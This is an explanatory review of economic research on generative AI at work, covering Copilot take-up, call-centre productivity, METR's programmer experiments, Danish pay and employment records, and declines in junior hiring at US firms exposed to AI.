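The number of documents people completed did not change either, which suggests that they did their existing work faster without taking on new responsibilities. But researchers at Berkeley who followed 200 workers at an American technology company for eight months found that they took on a wider range of tasks and did more of them at once, according to Hamilton, in *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time*. That study was not an experiment on the scale of Microsoft's, and people at a technology company may have had more freedom to redefine their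 jobs.

### Take-up depended on the employer

The average worker with access used Copilot in 41 percent of the weeks. Across firms, this average ranged from 6.3 to 75 percent. All 66 firms had volunteered for the experiment, so even those with low take-up had some interest in AI.

Differences in the type of work explain little of the variation in use between individuals. A worker's industry accounts for less than 5 percent of it, and how much they had previously used email, meetings and Word accounts for about 12 percent. The firm they worked for accounts for 26 percent. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management explain the differences between firms, but they had no data on either.

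Colleagues' access seems to have mattered less. The share of weeks in which workers used Copilot was less than one percentage point higher for those with the median share of colleagues on it than for similar workers whose colleagues had no access. However, users at firms with high take-up were more likely to use Copilot in meetings, while those at firms with low take-up tended to use it for email. Its meeting features may be more useful when several people use them.

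In the wider economy, too, workers in similar jobs differ in whether they use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that people use generative AI in many occupations, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers do. This uneven use is a problem for studies that identify adopters from purchases, because they count a firm whose staff ignore their licences the same as one whose staff use them every week.

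### Customer-support agents with an early assistant

Call centres record how many problems each agent resolves, so they measure output as well as time, whereas Copilot's logs measure only time. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The AI assistant suggested replies and linked to documentation, and the agents decided what to send. The company introduced it mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. The assistant used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model far weaker than those available now.

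Agents got access to the AI at different times because only two people could give the training and the company had a limited budget. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in output among agents who got the AI with the change among agents who did not have it. Agents with the AI resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it, but this gap overstates the AI's effect because the first group had already resolved 2.0 before they had it. After accounting for each agent's usual performance and growing experience, the researchers estimate a gain of 0.3 problems an hour, or 15 percent.

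Managers chose who went to training first, and they may have picked agents who were about to improve anyway. To check this, the researchers used the date when the first person in each agent's team got access, and the gain was no smaller. A small randomised pilot in August 2020 gave similar results, although the researchers had no data on its original control group, so they compared the participants with all other agents.

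The effect varied widely between agents. Output rose by 36 percent among the least skilled fifth and did not clearly change among the most skilled fifth, whose customers became slightly less satisfied. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year's experience resolved no more than before.

New agents normally resolved about 1.8 problems an hour at first and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Those who had the AI from their first day reached that rate in two months. The AI firm had given extra weight to the best agents' conversations in training the system, so the assistant probably passed on some of their knowledge. The best agents had little to learn from their own methods, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have accepted adequate suggestions instead of writing better replies themselves.

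Customers also asked to speak to a manager less often after support agents got the assistant. The share of chats with such a request fell by almost a quarter, from about 6 percent. Firms that hired AI specialists in the 2010s had a smaller share of managers, and one explanation was that AI helps junior staff solve problems they would otherwise pass to a manager. The fall in requests is some direct evidence for this, though the researchers saw only what customers asked for, not how many chats managers took over.

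### Learning and staff turnover

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the AI system's occasional outages, which lasted minutes or hours, to test whether agents had learned anything from using it. An agent who had only been copying the AI's replies should slow down when it stopped working. During these outages, agents who had used the AI for about three months finished chats faster than before they had it, while those who had used it for only a month were hardly faster.

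The estimates are imprecise. Chats were 15 to 25 percent shorter during AI failures than before the AI was introduced, compared with 10 to 15 percent shorter when it was working. Losing the AI should not make anyone faster, so the chats during failures probably differed in some way. More convincingly, agents who had closely followed the AI's suggestions in their first month kept their speed during failures, while those who had often ignored them did not. Low-skilled agents' messages also became more like those of high-skilled agents.

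Over the period the researchers measured, 25 percent of agents with less than six months' experience normally left. Access to the AI was associated with a drop in that rate of about 10 percentage points. Agents may have stayed because the work became easier and customers more polite, but the company may also have given access to people it expected to stay. The researchers could not compare each agent with their own past, as they did for output, because an agent can leave only once.

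### When people misjudge the time they save

Researchers often have no logs, so they have to ask workers how much time AI saves them. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), 77 percent of customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba agreed that an AI assistant improved their speed. Such answers are partly guesses, because nobody does the same task under identical conditions both with and without AI.

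In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measured how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent, but afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

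The slowdown applies to experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. It resembles the result for the best support agents, who gained little from the AI. The misjudgement may be more general, but METR knows of no other study that collected both estimates and experimental measurements from the same people (METR 2026). The gap of about 40 percentage points is therefore a reason to be cautious about reported savings, but researchers cannot use it to correct every survey.

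Overstated time savings would also affect how to read studies that found no effect on jobs. Meng and Chen's worst-case estimate of job losses, for example, depends on survey figures for the time AI saves. If AI saves less time than the surveys report, the largest possible loss is also smaller and would be even harder to detect.

### What METR found with newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new programmers took 4 percent less time, with a margin of error from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

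These figures are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them. The true saving is 4 hours out of 20, or 20 percent. If the programmer keeps three of those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is 1 hour out of 14, or 7 percent.

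METR concluded that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. AI tools have improved a great deal since then. Epoch AI, a research group, examined code that programmers contributed to OpenAI's coding tool Codex. On a small but growing share of days, one person's contributions would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these times, and people who build an AI coding tool are likely to be unusually good at using one.

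Doing a task faster does not necessarily make someone's work more valuable to the same degree. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project has little need for one. Even the estimates of value may be too high, since METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

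When AI saves one worker time, it can also create work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites records on 22,000 programmers from the company Faros AI. Individual programmers were still producing more in May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per programmer and the rate of incidents had grown several times faster than their output. The records do not come from an experiment, so AI may not have caused all of these changes. But a study that measures only how fast each person writes code would miss the added reviewing, bugs and incidents.

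### Whether the time saved turns into pay

The Copilot experiment lasted six months and included no data on pay, and METR timed individual tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had no pay records, but the support agents' contracts included bonuses for meeting targets, which managers estimated at 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. The managers believed that the AI had helped some agents earn more, but said that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them, which could end the gain in earnings.

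Suppose agents get a bonus for resolving two problems an hour, and the AI raises a typical agent's rate from 1.9 to 2.2. The agent now earns the bonus. If the company then raises the target to 2.3, the agent loses the bonus while still resolving more problems than before the AI, and the company keeps the gain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with about 12 percent fewer hours of work, so it could have employed fewer agents. But it might have needed as many agents or more if better support led more customers to ask for help. The researchers could not observe how many it went on to hire.

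The best agents' output did not rise with the AI, so they had the weakest claim to a bonus from it, even though their conversations had helped train it. Newer agents learned skills they might have taken to another employer, but the data do not follow agents after they leave. In Denmark, where researchers could track pay, average earnings stayed the same even though chatbot users reported saving time.

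## Danish workers and workplaces after ChatGPT

Experiments with AI assistants usually last a few months and rarely track pay, so they cannot show whether people who use AI earn more later. Researchers in Denmark asked 25,000 workers about chatbots and matched their answers to official pay records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' earnings and hours had changed no differently from those of similar non-users. A later Danish study found that small firms that adopted AI early were hiring less than expected, but it also found no change in wages.

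The first study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, is a 2026 revision of Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The finding on pay is the same in both versions, but the new one puts more weight on how workers' tasks changed.

### Matching survey answers to pay records

In November 2023 and again in November 2024, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people to take a survey designed by Humlum and Vestergaard, using an official digital mailbox that can reach every Dane. Those invited worked in 11 occupations in which chatbots can speed up at least one common task: teaching, journalism, software development, office clerical work, accounting, marketing, law, human resources, financial advice, IT support and customer support. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the 2024 survey. The researchers linked the answers to monthly records of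 pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

Only about 22 percent of the people invited completed the survey, and chatbot enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. To check this, the researchers offered a lottery prize and randomly varied it between 1,000 and 10,000 kroner. People offered larger prizes were more likely to respond, and those who did reported about the same chatbot use as respondents offered the smallest prize. That is reassuring, but the largest prize raised the response rate by only about 3 percentage points, and the check cannot cover people who would not have answered for any prize.

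The 2024 survey also went only to people working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so the comparison of users and non-users excludes someone who lost a marketing job in 2023 and had not found another by then.

### Employers' policies and chatbot use

By late 2024, 43 percent of the workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, and another 21 percent said their employer allowed it. Only 6 percent reported a ban. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbots, 61 percent had a chatbot provided by the employer and 39 percent had access to training.

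Many workers used chatbots without encouragement or support from their employer. Where employers did not encourage use, provide their own chatbot or offer training, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work at least once, and 7 percent used one every day. Where employers only encouraged use, these shares were 76 and 18 percent. Where they also provided a chatbot and training, the shares were 93 and 28 percent. The comparisons are between workers in the same occupation and are adjusted for age, gender and experience.

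Keen chatbot users may pay more attention to what their employer says about chatbots, which would exaggerate the link between encouragement and use. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also measured encouragement by what each worker's colleagues reported. By this measure, encouragement raised the share of workers who had used a chatbot by 73 percentage points, twice the increase estimated from workers' own reports. But the link between encouragement and time savings fell from 10 to 5 percentage points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

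Otherwise similar firms often differed in whether they encouraged workers to use AI. A firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement among workers in the same occupation. This makes it less likely that encouraging workplaces were already developing differently from others, although firms can differ in ways the records do not show.

### New tasks and saved time

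Chatbots sped up existing work and also created new work for some users. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users reported taking on new kinds of tasks because of them, compared with 8 percent at workplaces that did not.

About 42 percent of the new AI tasks were producing content, such as prompting a chatbot for product descriptions and refining the results. Another 35 percent were checking that AI output was accurate or that people were using AI properly. About a quarter were fitting AI into the workplace, such as legal staff writing their organisation's rules for using it.

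Some of the new work exists only because other people use AI. Many teachers now try to detect homework that their pupils wrote with a chatbot. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent said chatbots had added to their workload.

Humlum and Vestergaard report that 85 percent of users expected to spend any time a chatbot saved them on other tasks. About 30 percent expected to spend more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 percent expected to take more breaks or leisure. People could choose several answers. Because the question was about expectations, the answers are better evidence of workers' intentions than of how their working days changed. Some people may also have been reluctant to tell Statistics Denmark that they would take longer breaks.

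### Comparing users with non-users

To find out whether chatbots affected pay, Humlum and Vestergaard used an event study, a form of difference-in-differences that estimates the gap between two groups separately for each month before and after an event. The event here is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In simplified form, their model is:

log earnings = worker's usual level + that month's change for similar workers + that month's difference for chatbot users + error

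"Similar workers" means people of the same occupation, age, gender and experience. The model sets the difference between chatbot users and non-users to zero in November 2022, so the figure for any other month is the change in the gap from that month. For example, if users earned 9 percent more than non-users in November 2022 and 11 percent more in December 2024, the figure for December 2024 would be about 2 percent. The figures for months before November 2022 show whether the gap was already widening.

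The researchers counted anyone who had ever used a chatbot for work by late 2024 as a user. They split users into two groups by whether their employers encouraged chatbot use, and compared both groups with people who had never used a chatbot for work and whose employers did not encourage it. They did not know when each user had started, but they could use the 2023 survey to identify people who were already using ChatGPT.

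### The pay gap that came before ChatGPT

Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than the comparison group, and other users earned about 4 percent more. But both gaps existed before ChatGPT, just as most of the wage premium for early computer users existed before they used computers. After November 2022, neither group's earnings or hours changed differently from those of the comparison group.

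The month-by-month estimates rule out average effects on earnings of more than 3 percent. A second version of the model, with one estimate per year, rules out effects of more than 2 percent. The 2 percent limit is the headline result, but the 3 percent limit is safer if gains build up slowly. The second version subtracts a steady trend in users' earnings, estimated partly from the months after ChatGPT came out. If chatbots had raised users' pay a little every month, the model would have treated part of the gain as a trend unrelated to chatbots and subtracted it.

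Humlum and Vestergaard found that pay did not grow faster for daily chatbot users, for people who were already using ChatGPT by late 2023, or for people who said they saved more than an hour on days when they used a chatbot. It did not grow faster for people with new AI tasks either.

The researchers also compared all workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with all other workers, whether or not they used chatbots. This is a useful check because workers choose whether to use a chatbot but do not set their employer's policy. The researchers again found no effect on earnings, but this comparison is less precise because encouragement raised use by only 36 percentage points. If pay had risen by 1 percent more among encouraged workers, that would imply a gain of nearly 3 percent for those who used chatbots because of the encouragement.

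About 98 percent of chatbot users and more than 99 percent of non-users said that chatbots had not changed their earnings. Workers cannot know exactly what they would have earned without chatbots, but they would probably have noticed a large raise because of them.

### Why saved time may not have raised pay

The simplest explanation is that chatbots saved little time. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the savings from how often people used chatbots and how much time they said they saved on the days they used them. For instance, someone who uses a chatbot one day a week and saves 36 minutes that day saves 1.5 percent of a 40-hour week. The average user saved about 3 percent.

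If pay had risen in proportion to the time saved, users would have earned about 3 percent more, which the estimates nearly rule out. A 1 percent rise, a third of that gain, would have been too small to detect. The study is therefore good evidence that workers did not get the full value of the time they saved, but they may have got some of it. The true savings could also be smaller than 3 percent, since people sometimes overestimate how much time AI saves them, as METR's programmers did.

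Danish pay rules are another possible explanation. Collective agreements cover about 81 percent of workers, and an agreement that fixes pay by occupation and seniority leaves little room to reward someone for using a chatbot well. The table compares reported time savings with the share of covered workers whose pay is set centrally.

| Occupation | Working hours saved by users | Pay set centrally |
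|---|---|---|
| Marketing professionals | 6.1% | 13% |
| Software developers | 5.6% | 0% |
| IT support specialists | 3.5% | 12% |
| Office clerks | 2.2% | 35% |
| Teachers | 0.7% | 96% |
| All 11 occupations | 3.0% | 19% |

If rigid pay rules were the main reason, software developers and marketing professionals should have gained even if teachers did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found no clear gain in any occupation, but their estimates for single occupations are much less precise than the overall one, so a small raise for developers could easily have gone undetected.

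Whether workers should expect a raise also depends on who initiates the adoption. If workers learn to use a chatbot without their employer's help, other employers can benefit from the skill too, and competition for those workers should raise their pay. If the employer pays for the chatbot and the training, it can keep more of the gain. Humlum and Vestergaard found no raise in either case. This is more surprising for workers who learned on their own, unless chatbots are so easy to learn that employers don't need to pay extra for people who can use them.

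Some workers may have benefited in other ways. A fifth of users said chatbots had made their jobs more satisfying, and people may accept the same pay for easier or more interesting work.

Humlum and Vestergaard emphasise that employers are still reorganising work. Firms that adopt a major new technology often spend time and money on training and new procedures before they become more productive, a pattern that economists call the productivity J-curve. If an employee saves an hour on drafting and spends it writing guidelines for AI use, the firm does not yet have more to sell. In line with this, people who reported larger time savings were more likely to report new tasks. But the researchers had no data on output after ChatGPT came out, so they could not test whether the new tasks had taken up the time saved.

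The pay records end in December 2024, when most AI at work still depended on a person typing a request. Humlum and Vestergaard also assume in their theoretical model that a person prompts the AI. AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own may affect pay and employment differently.

### Users who changed occupation

The only clear change Humlum and Vestergaard found in the official records was that chatbot users changed occupation more often. They took each worker's occupation in December 2024 and looked up how many hours the person had worked in that occupation in every earlier month. Someone who had always worked full-time in IT support would have the same hours throughout, while a clerk who moved into IT support in early 2024 would have zero hours until the move.

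Between November 2022 and December 2024, users' hours in their latest occupation rose more than non-users' hours did, by about 4 percent of a full-time job. This difference is roughly what would result if 4 more users in every 100 had moved into a new full-time occupation.

The link was strongest in IT support and less clear among office clerks. It was absent among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal education. This fits the idea that chatbots help people do jobs they have not fully learned, as the AI assistant did for new customer-support agents. But changing occupation could also lead people to use chatbots, because someone new to a job has more questions to ask.

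Before ChatGPT, chatbot users had not been moving into their latest occupations any faster than non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard take this as evidence that users were not simply people who change jobs a lot. It is less helpful for telling whether chatbot use came before the move. A clerk who moved into IT support in 2021 had three years to learn the job before the survey, while one who moved in 2024 was still new to it. If being new to a job leads people to use chatbots, recent moves would be more common among users than non-users, but moves in 2021 would not.

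Users who changed occupation also saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is the study's most encouraging result for early users, but it does not measure how chatbots affected their earnings. The comparison group is everyone employed in both November 2022 and December 2024, including all those who stayed in the same occupation, and the calculation does not adjust for age or education. People often change occupation for better pay, so a fairer comparison would be with non-users who also changed occupation. If their earnings grew just as fast, the 12-point difference would come from changing occupation rather than from using AI.

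Only 3 of the 12 points come from moving into occupations with higher average wages. The rest could come from longer hours, promotions or the fast pay growth that is common early in a career.

Another result in the same table suggests that the typical gain was smaller. These workers earned 0.27 standard deviations more than the average employed Dane in November 2022 and 0.29 more in December 2024, a small improvement for a group whose earnings had grown 12 points faster. One possible reason is that averaging individual percentage changes gives a lot of weight to people who started with low pay. If one worker goes from part-time to full-time and from 10,000 to 20,000 kroner a month, while another stays at 50,000, the average of their percentage changes is 50 percent, but their combined earnings rise only 17 percent.

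The sample also leaves out some people who may have lost from AI, because it covers only people who were working in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024. It includes a shop assistant who had become an IT support specialist by then, but not a marketing assistant who had become a shop assistant. Humlum and Vestergaard partly addressed this by using the official records to follow everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces since before ChatGPT. Those at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use were no more likely to leave their occupation than those at other workplaces.

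The occupation records are also imperfect, because firms often fail to update an employee's code when the person changes roles. The survey and the records disagreed about the occupation of 13 percent of respondents. Users were only slightly more likely than non-users to have changed workplace, so many of their extra changes of occupation were probably within the same workplace, where the codes are least reliable.

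Even if chatbots caused all of the extra moves and the full 12-point gain, they would raise users' average earnings by only about 0.5 percent (4 percent of 12), well below what the pay comparison could detect.

### Effects on whole occupations

Comparing users with non-users cannot reveal a change that affects both groups equally, so Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such a change in other ways. The 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings stayed at about 20 percent before and after ChatGPT, which makes a large gain or loss for them as a whole unlikely. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also fared about the same as non-users elsewhere. A study of Finland they cite, by Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen, found that earnings and hours in exposed occupations have not changed differently from those in other occupations.

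Humlum and Vestergaard also used a theoretical model to estimate the effect on non-users. In the model, users affect non-users through the market, for example when users' firms produce more and take customers from competitors. If nothing has changed for users or for the workplaces that encourage AI use, little should have changed for anyone else. But this reasoning doesn't account for employers who might hold back on hiring or raises because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they already use it.

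An American study, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025), found a large gain for exposed occupations. The researchers defined an occupation's exposure as the share of its O\*NET tasks that appeared at least once in a sample of several million requests to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They compared each occupation with above-median exposure to a mix of less exposed occupations, weighted so that earnings in the mix had followed a similar path before ChatGPT.

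After ChatGPT came out, weekly earnings in the exposed occupations averaged $89 more (in 2010 prices) than this comparison predicted. Unemployment was almost unchanged. This does not directly contradict the Danish result, because a gain shared by everyone in an occupation would appear in a comparison of occupations but not in a comparison of users with non-users.

The $89 figure is doubtful, however. Between December 2022 and August 2025, weekly earnings rose by about $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and about $60 in the less exposed half. If AI accounted for $89 of the $105, exposed occupations would have gained only about $16 without it, far less than the others. Exposed occupations also tend to pay more, so the same percentage raise produces a larger gain in dollars. A 5 percent raise is worth $60 a week to someone who earns $1,200 but $35 to someone who earns $700.

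A change in how the data record high earnings may also have raised the estimate. Until April 2024, the data listed anyone who earned more than $2,884 a week as earning exactly that amount. Since then, they have used the average pay of the top 3 percent of earners instead. If one in 20 workers in an occupation is above the limit and their recorded pay jumps by $1,600, the occupation's average rises by $80 even though nobody got a raise. Earnings in exposed occupations rose sharply in 2024 and 2025, around the time of this change. Chen and colleagues mention the change but do not describe a correction for it.

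*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Apollo, also used data on Claude requests but estimated that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent after 2023. It found no detectable effect on employment. The two studies used similar exposure data but found opposite effects on wages, so the Danish comparison of actual users with non-users is the better evidence.

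### Employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in employment either. Total hours in the surveyed occupations changed similarly at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not, and the estimates rule out differences of more than 2 percent. Total pay and the rates at which people joined and left also changed similarly. Employees who were at workplaces that encouraged chatbots before ChatGPT's release worked as many hours as similar people elsewhere, whether they stayed or changed employer.

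Employers could still have used the time saved to cut jobs. The share of workers using chatbots was about 36 percentage points higher at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces, and each user saved about 3 percent of their hours. If employers had turned all the extra time saved into job cuts, hours would have fallen by only about 1 percent relative to other workplaces, which is too little for the researchers to detect. Colleagues' reports give a larger difference in chatbot use, which would imply a fall of about 2 percent, at the edge of what the researchers could detect.

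### Slower growth at small Danish firms

Economists at Denmark's central bank have since followed firms for another year and found lower employment at those that adopted AI early. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used Statistics Denmark's survey of firms' technology, which has included questions about AI every year since 2022, to identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 percent that year to 43 percent in 2025, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) put it at 59 percent in September 2026.

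Bonin and colleagues estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far its employment later departed from that trend. They compared adopters with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use. Relative to these non-adopters, adopters' employment was about 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025.

| Employment at adopters, late 2025 | Difference from trend, relative to non-adopters |
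|---|---|
| All adopters | −11% |
| Fewer than 100 full-time equivalent workers | about −15% |
| Larger firms | No clear change |
| AI-exposed occupations | −25% |
| Other occupations | −7% |

The gap came from reduced hiring, not more people leaving. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about 24 percent below trend. Large adopters kept their total employment on trend but shifted it from exposed occupations to others. Wages did not change.

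An employer can be 11 percent below trend and still be growing. Suppose a firm grew by 10 percent a year in 2021 and 2022, then by 6 percent a year for the next three years. It would employ 19 percent more people than at the end of 2022. Had it kept growing at 10 percent, it would employ 33 percent more, so it is about 10 percent below trend.

One weakness of this method is that it estimates trends from only two years, 2021 and 2022, when many firms were recovering from the pandemic. If adopters had been growing unusually fast in those years, they would probably have slowed more than other firms even without AI. Their distance from trend would then have widened steadily from 2023, as it did. Adopters and non-adopters both stayed close to their trends before 2023, but this does little to rule out that explanation, because the researchers estimated the trends from those same two years.

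The difference between occupations is better evidence that AI played a part. A general slowdown at adopting firms would not obviously reduce employment by 25 percent in exposed occupations and only 7 percent in others. But a 25 percent fall is much larger than the roughly 3 percent of working hours that Danish chatbot users reported saving in late 2024. Firms may have used AI much more heavily by 2025, or stopped hiring because they expected to do so soon. Bonin and colleagues suggest that a firm's AI use and its employment are probably both part of a wider strategy, and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

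### Why the two Danish studies differ on employment

The extra year of data does not fully explain why Bonin and colleagues found a decline and Humlum and Vestergaard did not. The gap in Bonin and colleagues' data was already about 6 percent around the time the earlier study's records end, three times the limit that Humlum and Vestergaard report.

Firm size probably explains part of the difference. The decline came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent workers. Humlum and Vestergaard's workplace estimates are based on individual survey respondents, so large workplaces with many respondents count for more than small ones, and a decline at small firms would affect the average less.

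The studies also use different comparison groups. At workplaces that offered no encouragement, chatbot or training, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot anyway, which weakens the contrast with workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Bonin and colleagues compared adopters with firms that reported no AI use. This contrast is sharper but more open to selection bias, because firms that adopt AI differ from other firms more than firms that encourage chatbots do. In Denmark, firm size and digital infrastructure both predict AI adoption, according to Pulito and colleagues, but firm size had no clear link with encouraging chatbots.

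The slowdown at small adopters has not visibly reduced total employment in Denmark, because these firms employ too few people to affect it much. Employment has fallen in industries that are more exposed to AI, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of this pattern to firms that adopted AI. The rest comes from firms in these industries shrinking whether or not they used AI.

Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, infers that people the adopting firms would otherwise have hired found work elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). The national total is consistent with this, but it does not show what jobs these people found or what they were paid. Researchers would have to follow these people to find out, and no record identifies them.

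## Whether firms that adopt generative AI hire fewer junior workers

Employment at the small Danish firms that adopted AI early fell below its earlier growth trend because they hired less, not because more people left. A slowdown in hiring is hardest on people starting their careers, who don't yet have jobs. In the United States, employment of young workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. At firms that advertise for staff to build generative AI into their work, junior employment has also fallen by about 9 percent relative to other firms. Employment of young workers has fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at others.

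### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a study by three Stanford economists, who revised it in August 2026. They used ADP payroll records for firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, based on GPT-4's ratings of how much language models could help with each task.

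Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

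The gap came from hiring. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure.

The Stanford researchers also used data on requests to Claude, which Anthropic classifies by whether people hand over a task or work on it with the chatbot. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher. The link was weaker among older workers. The share of tasks people worked on with the chatbot had no clear link with young workers' employment. Economists would expect this pattern if AI replaced beginners' work, although the people sending the requests may not work in the occupations concerned.

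All of these figures measure exposure to AI, not adoption. ADP's data do not identify the firms, so the researchers could not tell which ones use AI. They compared states instead and found that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most, and by less elsewhere. But those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

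The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients. In ADP's data, young workers' employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the difference was only 2 points and could be zero. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey. The results differ most in education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed occupations did better than others according to the survey but slightly worse according to ADP's data. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference. Young people may also have found work at firms outside the ADP sample, which includes few firms with under ten employees.

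### Comparing jobs at the same firm

Exposed young workers may simply have worked for firms that were doing badly. To check this, the Stanford researchers compared jobs within each firm. In simplified form, their model for each age group is:

log employment in an exposure group = firm's usual level in that group + change affecting the whole firm that month + that month's difference for exposed jobs + error

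If a bank freezes all hiring because profits are down, the second term absorbs the effect. The third term changes only if the bank cuts back more on young analysts than on, say, young security guards.

The table shows the estimated difference for 22- to 25-year-olds. The strict rules leave out firms with few young workers.

| | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version, strict rules | −11% | −10% |
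| June 2026 data, strict rules | −5%* | −12% |
| June 2026 data, looser rules | −7% | −11% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Under the strict rules, the estimate for the most exposed fifth has halved since the first version of the study. The researchers have since added a year of data, improved how they matched job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. Earlier versions emphasised the comparison within firms most, while the current one leads with the simpler estimate of 19 percent. Every estimate still points to a decline, but the evidence that it happened within firms is weaker than it first seemed. The comparison within firms also cannot account for a slump that affected an occupation at every firm at once.

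### American firms that advertised for AI staff

A more direct test is to find the firms that use AI and see whether they have cut junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger did this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using online résumés and 199 million job adverts collected by Revelio Labs. They picked out about 603,000 adverts with terms such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering", then used a language model to narrow these to about 132,000 adverts for "GenAI integrators", people whose job is to build generative AI into a firm's work.

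A firm counts as an adopter if it posted at least one advert for an integrator, such as an engineer to connect a language model to an insurer's claims system. A marketing agency whose staff all use ChatGPT does not count unless it has posted such an advert.

By this definition, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had adopted generative AI by March 2025. These adopters made up 3.7 percent of firms but 16 percent of employment, because they had 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms. To check the definition, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at how employees described their jobs on LinkedIn. After ChatGPT's release, mentions of generative AI increased much more at adopters than at other firms.

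Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters and was about 9 percent lower than at other firms after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to.

To rule out problems that affected whole firms, the researchers also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm. They estimated that junior employment at adopters fell by about 9 percent relative to senior employment, after subtracting the corresponding change at other firms. Among juniors at adopters, employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7 percent relative to the least exposed ones between late 2022 and early 2025, and there was no such decline among seniors.

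The job adverts offer some evidence that AI took over junior tasks. After ChatGPT's release, firms that adopted AI became less likely to list tasks exposed to AI in adverts for junior jobs, but not in adverts for senior jobs. The result for juniors alone is only marginally significant.

### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

The decline in junior employment at adopters came from reduced hiring, as in the payroll data. After 2022, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than expected from the change at other firms. Junior departures also fell, by 1.1 a quarter.

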